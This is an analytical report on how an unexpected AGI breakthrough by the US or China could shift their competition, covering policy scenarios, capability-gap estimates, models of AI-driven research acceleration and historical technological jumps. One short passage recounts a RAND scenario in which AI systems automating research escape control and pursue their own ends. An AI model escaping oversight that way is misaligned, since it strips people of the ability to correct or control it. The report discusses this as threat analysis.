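# Reaching AGI by surprise: how an unexpected breakthrough by one country would affect the race

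## What it means for a country to reach AGI by surprise

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The companies closest to building it are American and Chinese, and most accounts of the competition between the two countries assume that each knows roughly how advanced the other is. A country would reach AGI by surprise if it did so through a technical advance that its rivals did not expect, and that its own government may not have expected either. No one has seen this happen, so analysis of it relies on scenarios by policy researchers, older cases of technological surprise, and the present state of AI.

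### The terms

Whether a country has reached AGI depends on the definition used. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American policy institute RAND, defines AGI as an AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A system might write software better than nearly anyone and still fail at some ordinary office job, so it could meet the CNAS definition years before it met RAND's. One government could then announce that it had AGI while another denied it, and each would be right by its own definition. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants in crisis exercises at RAND based their advice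 to the US government on how much time they thought it had, and that this judgment depended on what each of them understood AGI to be.

A breakthrough here means an advance that raises AI capability far beyond what the earlier trend in spending, computing power and methods implied. A model that is better because its developer spent ten times as much does not count. The advance might come, for example, from a new method or from AI systems that take over AI research.

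Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it, and a fast takeoff lasts days to months. Lead time is the calendar time between one country reaching a capability and its nearest rival reaching it. The importance of a lead depends on how long takeoff lasts. Suppose the leader's takeoff lasts T months, and the rival starts L months later and moves at the same pace. If L is greater than T, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If L is smaller, the leader is alone for a fraction L/T of its takeoff. A six-month lead therefore covers all of a three-month takeoff but only a tenth of a five-year one. People who agree about the size of a lead can disagree about its importance because they expect takeoffs of different lengths. Equal pace is a strong assumption, since the leader might use its AI to pull away and the rival might copy or steal the leader's work.

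The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others. Bostrom argued that a faster takeoff makes it more likely that a single project gains such a lead. First-mover advantage is a much weaker idea that covers any lasting benefit a country gets from arriving first, such as a few years of extra growth. Many analysts doubt that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. According to the CNAS report, a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and could sometimes fail to do so.

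### Four ways to be surprised, and two parties

A state can fail to foresee that an advance is possible, when it will come, who will make it, or what the resulting system can do. These failures can occur separately, and they leave a government in different positions. If it never thought the advance possible, it has no programme of its own to speed up and no analysts who know what to look for. If it is wrong only about the date, it may have sensible plans for the wrong year. If it is wrong about who will succeed, it was watching the wrong laboratory or country. A government can also know that a rival has a new system and who built it, but not know that the system can, for example, break into its military networks.

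The closest thing to a test case so far came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, most people had never heard of the firm, its model rivalled the best American ones, and it claimed a training cost of only $6 million. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on, lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the release a Sputnik moment. But the surprise was who had built the model and how cheaply. American systems could already do what DeepSeek's did, so the release did not show that a new kind of capability was possible, and China did not take the lead. If catching up had this effect on markets and on opinion in Washington, overtaking the United States might have a much larger one.

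A breakthrough may also surprise a rival, the developer's own government, or both. A government running a secret project would know about a breakthrough before its rival did. If a private company keeps a result to itself, both governments may be unaware of it. The rival could even find out first, if it has spies inside the company and the company hasn't told its own government.

Either government could be surprised by a company in its own country, because companies do most of the AI development in both China and the United States. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) reported in *AI and Geopolitics*, an earlier RAND paper, that people already considered the US government behind the leading developers in its understanding of AI. They blamed slow policymaking, salaries too low to attract scarce talent, and uncertainty about whether and how to regulate, and they did not expect this to change. China's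 government has an additional check, since it reviews models before their public release, as an opinion article in The Cipher Brief notes, but that review might miss a result that a laboratory has not yet turned into a product. The same article describes Chinese AI as a fiercely competitive commercial field that outsiders mistake for a state-run monolith.

### Scale or insight

How likely a surprise is depends on what decides the race. If scale decides it, meaning the quantity of chips, electricity and money behind each model, outsiders can estimate who is ahead, because data centres are large and the companies that build them announce their budgets to shareholders. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion between them in 2026 alone,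 while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI. If scale does decide the race, China would find it hard to surprise other countries, because its build-up would be visible years beforehand.

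The count is much less informative if an insight decides the race. For months, a new training method or a new architecture (the basic design of a neural network) may be known to only a few researchers. In 2023 Pavel and colleagues reported a belief among experts that the next breakthrough could come from smaller models with new architectures, and added that nobody can reliably predict where the next revolutionary advance will come from. Their support for this belief was an April 2023 magazine article in which the head of OpenAI declared the age of giant models over. The industry's 2026 spending plans suggest that the people with the most at stake are betting largely on scale, though this does not rule out such a breakthrough.

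In practice the two mix, since an insight needs hardware to run on. A method discovered in the United States could run in American data centres at once, while the same method discovered in China would have a fraction of that capacity. However, Pavel and colleagues (2025) observe that an unexpected breakthrough could dramatically lower the resources that AGI requires, and that AGI might then spread quickly to many actors. Such a breakthrough may not help its discoverer for long unless the discoverer can keep it secret. An insight would favour one country most if it worked only at great scale or if nobody else could learn it.

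Having fewer chips may also push a country to search harder for insights. Chan describes how Chinese laboratories have turned to algorithms and engineering to make up for a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek devised a less compute-intensive form of attention, the operation by which a model relates each piece of text to the others. Moonshot AI built a variant that handles up to a million tokens (word fragments) with much less computation. These advances made models more efficient, but none has put a Chinese model in the lead.

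### What the published scenarios assume

The best-known scenarios on the subject come from a 2023 RAND paper, for which Pavel and colleagues sketched four versions of who might control AI and asked technologists, policymakers and scholars to criticise them. In one, "Chinese Surprise", Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announce a major breakthrough that surprises the world. The scenario assumes that policymakers in the rich democracies overlook Chinese progress and play it down. It also assumes that Chinese organisations receive vast government funding and benefit from the data of a very large population, and that industry, universities and the military share one computing infrastructure.

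All of these are matters of scale, and a careful observer could have watched most of them. The surprise in the sketch comes mostly from inattention, rather than from secrecy or a new idea. The sketch ends when American leaders become intensely worried about a military disadvantage, and it doesn't cover what the Chinese system can do, whether it amounts to AGI, or how long the lead lasts. It also seems to feature the wrong sort of actor, judging by the one real case. The shock of January 2025 came from a little-known start-up with fewer resources.

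The experts RAND consulted thought the sketch unlikely. Their consensus was that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance, because the United States was better at empowering private innovators. They thought China might instead lead in putting existing AI to use in its industries and weapons. Their forecast of no major Chinese advance has held up reasonably well, since no Chinese laboratory has overtaken the American leaders in general capability. Their reason for it looks weaker, because Chan told Congress that Chinese laboratories are making genuine innovations and that American researchers recognise them as such. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the same paper's statement that nobody can predict where the next advance will come from. Chinese researchers are cautious too. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that speakers from Alibaba,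 Tencent and leading start-ups, at a conference in Beijing, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years below 20 percent. One of them thought even that might be highly optimistic.

For the 2025 report, Pavel and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 26 experts and produced eight scenarios, sorted by whether one actor or many develop AGI and by who gains power as a result. They chose the scenarios for their impact and said they were not predictions. They also warned that most of the interviewees were AI specialists, so the scenarios may share that group's blind spots. Four of the eight are centralised, meaning that a single actor leads.

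In "The New '90s" the leader is the United States. American companies build AGI in close partnership with the government, which takes direct control because the technology favours attackers. Foreign rivals fall more than a year behind in creating AGI and years behind in using it. The scenario suggests this could happen because export controls on chips hold, security at the laboratories prevents theft, or foreigners fail to find another technical route. The last of these reasons rules out the kind of foreign breakthrough that would change the outcome. In "Authoritarian Advantage" China leads because AGI suits authoritarian government. It helps with surveillance and planning, and it gives rulers honest advice that their subordinates would not. China's lead is in commercial and social use, and the scenario does not describe a Chinese technical breakthrough.

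In "The AGI Coup", AI systems bring about a rapid jump by working on AI research, but they escape control and pursue their own ends, so no country gains from it. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China watches the American lead grow and takes radical action, perhaps against Taiwan, before the gap becomes permanent. This is nearly the opposite of surprise, because China is acting on what it sees, or believes it sees, coming.

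The 2023 paper describes a surprise but doesn't cover much about AGI. The 2025 report is about AGI but involves little surprise, and none of its four centralised futures begins with one country finding something that the others had not thought of. The report does quote a warning that the economist Thomas Schelling wrote for a book about Pearl Harbor, against the tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable", which applies fairly well to this omission.

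The CNAS framework follows the United States and China through four phases: both pursue AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. Its recommendations include a plan to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China reaches AGI first. It also includes the caveat that AGI might be neither discrete nor observable, in which case the phases would blur together. That would complicate the idea of a surprise arrival, because a country could reach AGI without knowing it, and its rival could be surprised only in retrospect.

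### The gap in late 2026

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. China has a wider field, which includes the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. An analyst who wants to know where a surprise might come from would find dozens of laboratories harder to follow than three, although most of the Chinese ones are poor. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

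Estimates of the gap between the two countries vary, partly because they measure different things. The most common unit is months. 80,000 Hours reports that across dozens of tests the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a gap of six to seven months. Ahmed (2026) wrote in November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) took effect. The article in The Cipher Brief puts the gap at two to three months, much lower than the other estimates, but gives no measurement to support it.

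China's progress in closing the gap with the US looks more dramatic in percentages. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the performance gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over a year, then fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent.

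Months are a better measure of lead time than percentage gaps in test scores, because percentage gaps shrink as models approach the top of a test, whether or not anybody is catching up. If the best American score on a test rose from 80 to 90 over the past six months, a Chinese model that scores 80 today is six months behind, and its score is 11 percent lower. If the best American score on an easier test rose from 94 to 97 over the same period, a Chinese model that scores 94 today is also six months behind, but its score is only 3 percent lower.

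*La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek survey published in Spanish by El Financiero, makes a serious case for the other view. It reports that China is closing the gap fast and leads on some indicators, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, is almost level with Anthropic's best model. Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI also had seven models build a shop website from the same instructions. Most of them produced a fully working site. The job cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. The test is good evidence about price but weak evidence about the frontier, because a task that most models complete cannot show which of them is the most capable.

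None of these figures can rule out a surprise, because outsiders can test only the models that a company lets them use, and a hidden breakthrough would not appear in the results. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes an anxiety in Washington that has outlasted the DeepSeek shock. Although evaluations keep showing China months behind, people still wonder whether it has a secret advantage that the tests miss. Qian considers this largely a psychological problem, and the published evidence supports this view, but benchmarks can't easily dispel the worry.

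The present gap of six or seven months also depends on imitation. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow America closely by learning from released models, published ideas and proven shortcuts. An American company that kept a breakthrough secret would give China much less to learn from, so its lead may be longer than six or seven months.

### Whether China is racing for AGI

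The word "race" implies that both sides want the same thing, and American policy mostly assumes they do. The White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts", as 80,000 Hours recounts.

Chan disputes the premise, and told Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He said they treat AI as a general-purpose technology for improving manufacturing, health care, research and public services, citing the 2017 national plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative. The programme he compares to the Manhattan Project aims at self-sufficiency in semiconductors. He allows that some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI. According to the CNAS assessment, which is less definite, AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide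 the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

Official plans are decent evidence of where public money goes, but weaker evidence of what a government would do if its prospects changed, and they would not include a secret programme. Chan himself attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of computing power and capital. If he is right, the lack of a Chinese drive for AGI reflects the resources AGI currently requires as well as what Beijing wants, and a breakthrough that greatly reduced those requirements would remove one of the main reasons for holding back. The first people to learn of such a breakthrough might work at a company that had been pursuing AGI for its own reasons, in a country whose government had not made it a goal.

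## Where a sudden jump in AI capability could come from

A country could leap ahead of what its rivals expect in at least three ways. Its researchers could find a better method and run it on chips they already have. Steady gains in reliability could add up until AI systems complete long tasks they used to fail. Or AI systems could take over much of AI research and speed it up. These mechanisms need different inputs and could fail for different reasons, so someone who finds one implausible may still have to take another seriously.

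### A new method for chips that already exist

An overhang is computing power already installed that a new method could use at once. A company that wants a much better model normally has to buy more chips, build somewhere to put them and find the electricity, which can take years. If the only thing missing is a new method, the company can skip these steps once someone finds it. The potential jump also grows as more hardware is installed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, a method found two years later could use about eleven times as much computing capacity.

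In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, argues that a jump of this kind could happen. He thinks large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products, will never become AGI as he understands it. His test is whether an AI could found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He expects a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, to eventually pass this test.

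Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. In his view, the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. The brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets without any change to this design. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and no simulation based on them has come close to doing what a cortex does. He concludes that there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has worked out yet.

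He also thinks the new approach would need very few resources. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run an AI with human abilities at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. Once the approach does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take between 0 and 30 more person-years of research, which a small team could finish in a year or two. By then the world would have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of such systems, and tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could afford to train one.

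One objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear long after they first became possible, but he lists a few that did, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that had gone unsolved despite a $1 million prize. This last example may no longer hold, because a mathematician at Anthropic claimed in November 2026 to have found a proof while working with Claude, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Nobody had verified the claim when the article appeared. A correct proof would also count against Byrnes's view of what LLMs can do.

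In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes also argues against people who expect smooth progress, which he says requires a bottleneck that takes a long time to remove. The bottleneck would have to let early versions of the new system do impressive things while still holding back later ones. For LLMs, computing power has arguably been that bottleneck. If the new algorithm needs very little computing power, something else would have to limit progress, and Byrnes doubts that anything will.

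The brain is good evidence that such an algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that anyone will find it soon or that the first working version will be efficient. Byrnes notes that decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced it, and he puts AGI 5 to 25 years away. His estimate of the computing power needed rests on his own opinions about what the brain computes. A system that learned at human speed might also need years of experience before it was much use, unless its owners ran it faster on more chips.

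His view of LLMs has shifted a little as well. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (early 2026), he withdrew his earlier statement that LLMs would plateau and conceded that their recent abilities would probably have surprised him. He still thinks they struggle with tasks unlike anything in their training data. This claim is more defensible than his earlier one but harder to test.

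The evidence about where past gains came from is firmer, and it mostly suggests an advantage for developers with a lot of computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of hundreds of models, estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations were responsible by removing individual ones from a small modern model and measuring how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested factors, the total stayed below a factor of 100.

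They then compared the transformer, the architecture that LLMs use, with the older design it replaced, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continues up to the scale of training in 2023, the LSTM would need about 350 times as much. A smaller gain, about 3.7 times, came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Together these two changes account for 88 percent of the gains the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

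This supports one part of Byrnes's picture, since most of the progress came from a rare change of architecture. But the change helped developers with large budgets most, and a small team that tried the transformer on a few chips would have seen a fairly modest improvement. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. A small team would probably discard such an algorithm. Byrnes answers that the relation between computing power and performance in today's models is irrelevant to a very different algorithm. He may be right, but in that case past progress in AI provides little support for his numbers either.

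The experiments have serious limits. The largest model had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), so the advantage of 350 is a long extrapolation. The experiments also did not test the reinforcement learning that has driven much recent progress. Their result conflicts with *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which looked for gains that grow with scale and found the effect negligible. Historical data may be a poor way to settle this, because computing power grew over time, making it hard to separate new methods from old methods that worked better on bigger machines. Controlled experiments avoid this problem, so they are the better evidence here despite their small scale.

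If Gundlach and colleagues are right, an overhang could arise without a discovery about how the brain works. A laboratory with large data centres might try a neglected method at full size, possibly one that had been public for years, and find that it works far better than small tests had suggested. The transformer's estimated advantage in 2023 was more than forty times its advantage in the smallest comparison, so the difference can be large enough to surprise the laboratory as well as its rivals.

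A jump from a new method would not happen if no such method exists or if LLMs reach AGI first. The jump would be slower if the method needed special chips or a long period of learning. The discovery might also give no country a lead, because people who work on new approaches tend to publish their results, as Byrnes observes.

### When small gains in reliability add up

An AI's abilities can jump suddenly even if the underlying system improves gradually, because one uncorrected mistake can spoil a task with many steps. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. Raising its accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent therefore raises its success rate on a 100-step task from 37 to 90 percent.

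| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy on single steps from 99 to 99.9 percent turns a system that usually fails a 100-step task into one that usually completes it. Two countries whose systems differ by less than one point on a test of single steps could therefore differ by more than 50 points on the long task.

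How sudden this would be depends on how fast errors fall. Suppose a developer halves its system's error rate every six months, starting from 4 percent per step. At first the system completes the 100-step task 2 percent of the time. Success rises to 13 percent after six months, 37 percent after a year and 61 percent after a year and a half. A rival that measured error rates could anticipate this fast rise, but someone who looked only at whether AI could do the whole task would have much less warning.

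A truly sudden jump in capability requires the error rate itself to drop suddenly. Better self-checking could cause this. If a system makes a mistake on 1 percent of its steps but learns to catch nine out of ten mistakes in time, its effective error rate falls to 0.1 percent. Its success rate on a 100-step task then rises from 37 to 90 percent. This single improvement might need no new chips and very little training.

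Real mistakes are not independent, however, which usually makes the threshold less sharp. A system that lacks the skill for one step will fail there every time, however reliable it is elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues report that in AI research, recent models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but do poorly on complex debugging. With skills this uneven, different tasks would become feasible at different times, which could produce a series of small surprises.

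AI progress so far looks more like steady growth than a sudden jump. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Byrnes's interviewer noted in February 2026 that this length had grown from well under an hour to perhaps fourteen hours, though METR's test was running short of tasks that were hard enough. Falling error rates would produce this pattern, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a system can finish at a given success rate.

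Measurements can also miss progress made before a capability appears. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computing power needed to match a landmark 2012 image-recognition system fell 44-fold in seven years. They suspected that efficiency had improved much faster before 2012, when it couldn't be measured because no system could yet do the task. If they are right, a trend measured from the first success will understate how quickly the next new capability could arrive.

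### AI systems that do AI research

AI research may be the long task with the largest consequences, because a system that can do it helps to build its own successor. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But research also tends to get harder as the easier discoveries run out, so an explosion might not follow. A simple model from the economics of innovation shows when AI's contribution to research outweighs this growing difficulty.

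Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how efficiently it turns computing power into performance, and let R be research effort. Suppose that software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−b) R^a

Here a measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. While people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire and equip them. Now suppose that AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Replacing R with A, and leaving out a constant, gives dA/dt = A^(1+a−b). Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

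growth rate of A = A^(a−b)

The growth rate of software rises as software improves only if a is greater than b. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If b is greater, it falls, even though AI does all the research.

A small difference between a and b can greatly change the pace of progress. Suppose that the first doubling of A takes six months. If a exceeds b by 0.2, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and the tenth takes less than two months. If b exceeds a by 0.2, each doubling takes 15 percent longer, and the tenth takes 21 months. Even in the second case, progress could surge at the start, because automation might add a very large number of researchers at once. When a exceeds b, a leader also pulls away from anyone following the same path. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) identifies the belief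 that this gap will widen as central for those who expect the first country to dominate the rest.

The assumption that research effort rises in proportion to A is convenient but rather crude. Cunningham and colleagues, economists and AI researchers led from METR, replace it with measurable quantities. They multiply three numbers: the return to research (a/b in the model above), how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. If the product is greater than one, progress keeps speeding up without any more people or chips.

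They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of better algorithms on capability at 6.5, based on how scores have risen with computing power. The product then exceeds one if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15 percent, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research that much more productive.

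The actual gain seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it appears to be getting stronger.

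Other plausible assumptions could change this result in either direction. The group also lists a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, a factor of ten per year instead of three. Using it and changing nothing else lowers the requirement from 15 percent to about 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent would be enough. Recent gains may also have been faster than the average. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points, it would amount to 19 percent per point. However, the survey concerned the productivity of staff, and salaries have made up only about a third of the cost of developing models. If staff account for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in their work raises the total by a factor of about 1.6, which is only 3 percent per point. This last correction outweighs either of the others, so the group's conclusion seems right for now, but a few better measurements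 could overturn it.

A feedback loop in AI research speeds up progress even if it is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose each improvement eventually leads to half as much further improvement, which leads to a quarter as much, and so on. The total is twice the original improvement. In general, if each improvement leads to s times as much further improvement, and s is below 1, the loop multiplies progress by 1/(1−s), which is 5 when s is 0.8 and 10 when s is 0.9. If s rose steadily, the effect would be moderate for a long time and then very large, without any particular discovery marking the change. This may be the most likely way for AI research to produce a surprise, since everyone involved could see AI becoming a little more useful each month and still misjudge what would follow.

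*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above one, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. This can start at any level of capability, and before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be fast while the number is below one. A laboratory could therefore cross this threshold without knowing it, or wrongly believe it had.

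### What AI was contributing to research in 2026

Most of the direct evidence comes from the companies. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect, the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of its human researchers. Models from 2025 did better half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

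These numbers all suggest that AI is speeding up AI research, but none measures by how much. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, particularly when a machine can write them with little effort from anyone. OpenAI's figure shows that the company values AI's help, but a 100-fold rise could still leave a small share. Self-reports also vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR in May 2026 put their own gain at between 1.4 and 2 times, well below the estimate by Anthropic's staff. People may also be bad at judging this, since a 2025 METR experiment found that AI made experienced programmers slower even though they thought it had made them faster. The best evidence would be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, but outsiders don't have good figures for the computing power behind models released since 2024.

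Forecasts were more cautious a year earlier. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) whether the growth of effective computing power, which combines hardware and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, so they can't be used to measure how much opinion changed.

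Common Dreams reported that by November Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, was warning that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. In the Defense One article *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year. Executives such as Clark and Wang see results that outsiders do not, but they have a commercial interest in how powerful their products seem. Their statements are a reason to take the possibility seriously, but they are weak evidence of how strong the feedback is.

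### What could hold automated research back

The main objection to a software-driven explosion is that researchers need chips as well as ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing power for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. In the model, this would make extra research effort less and less useful, and the loop would weaken. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how easily research labour can replace experimental computing power was inconclusive.

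The findings of Gundlach and colleagues add a further difficulty. If better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips will run out of useful improvements. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the study behind the Epoch index, notes that if algorithmic gains depend on scale, the gain at a fixed budget could be much larger for a developer with a bigger budget. An explosion without new chips would then be easier for a country that already had many.

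A jump is still possible despite a shortage of computing power. Better researchers might choose more informative experiments or run them on fewer chips, and AI could raise capability a long way before the shortage began to limit progress. More capable AI also earns more money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a fuller version of their model. It can sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, but they expect it to work more slowly. It is also easier to obstruct. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

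An acceleration might also stop early because AI's abilities are uneven. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a thousand times more efficient, the total computing power needed falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can help with the other process. They think spurts are likely, since AI will probably make faster progress where checking results takes few resources, such as making models run more efficiently, than where each test takes many, such as designing new architectures.

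An acceleration could also be narrow. The loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, which does not necessarily make it better at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. A country might suddenly acquire systems that far surpass any human at software and mathematics but still fall short of AGI by RAND's definition. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

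They add that a narrow system, while trying to raise its score on a benchmark, might accidentally discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning during use. This is close to the ability that Byrnes thinks LLMs lack. He doubts that LLMs will find the new paradigm by themselves, but expects them to be useful research tools, as earlier software was. If he is right that the algorithm exists but wrong about who will find it, the most likely discoverer is a laboratory that already has the best AI researchers and some of the largest data centres. It could start using the new method at once.

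## How often technology jumps, and whether AI does

Most technologies improve gradually, but a few have jumped far ahead of their earlier trend. Past jumps give a rough idea of how often to expect one, and AI now has enough of a record to compare with that history.

### Counting jumps in other technologies

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), a study by the research group AI Impacts, looked for jumps in 38 historical trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record that had been rising by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine now raises it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. The group counted a jump as large if it reached 100 years. It also judged whether the earlier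 trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out, because almost anything can look like a jump in sparse or noisy data.

The group found 88 jumps of at least ten years, most of them from unclear trends. Only ten events produced a clear jump of more than 100 years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) describes all ten: an Egyptian pyramid, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile, and a new kind of superconductor.

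Some of these brought their owners little benefit. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The German gun could shoot 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it carried a small payload and was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. Grace found that jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as size, than in measures of how well the product did its job.

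Other jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but none could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic until 1919. The first to cross flew about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, so sixteen years of improvement showed up in the speed record for Atlantic crossings at once. Missiles made a similar leap in 1957, because a ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. That jump would have surprised only people who watched the record for crossings, since, as Grace notes, someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted it.

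### The nuclear weapon

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump was equal to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

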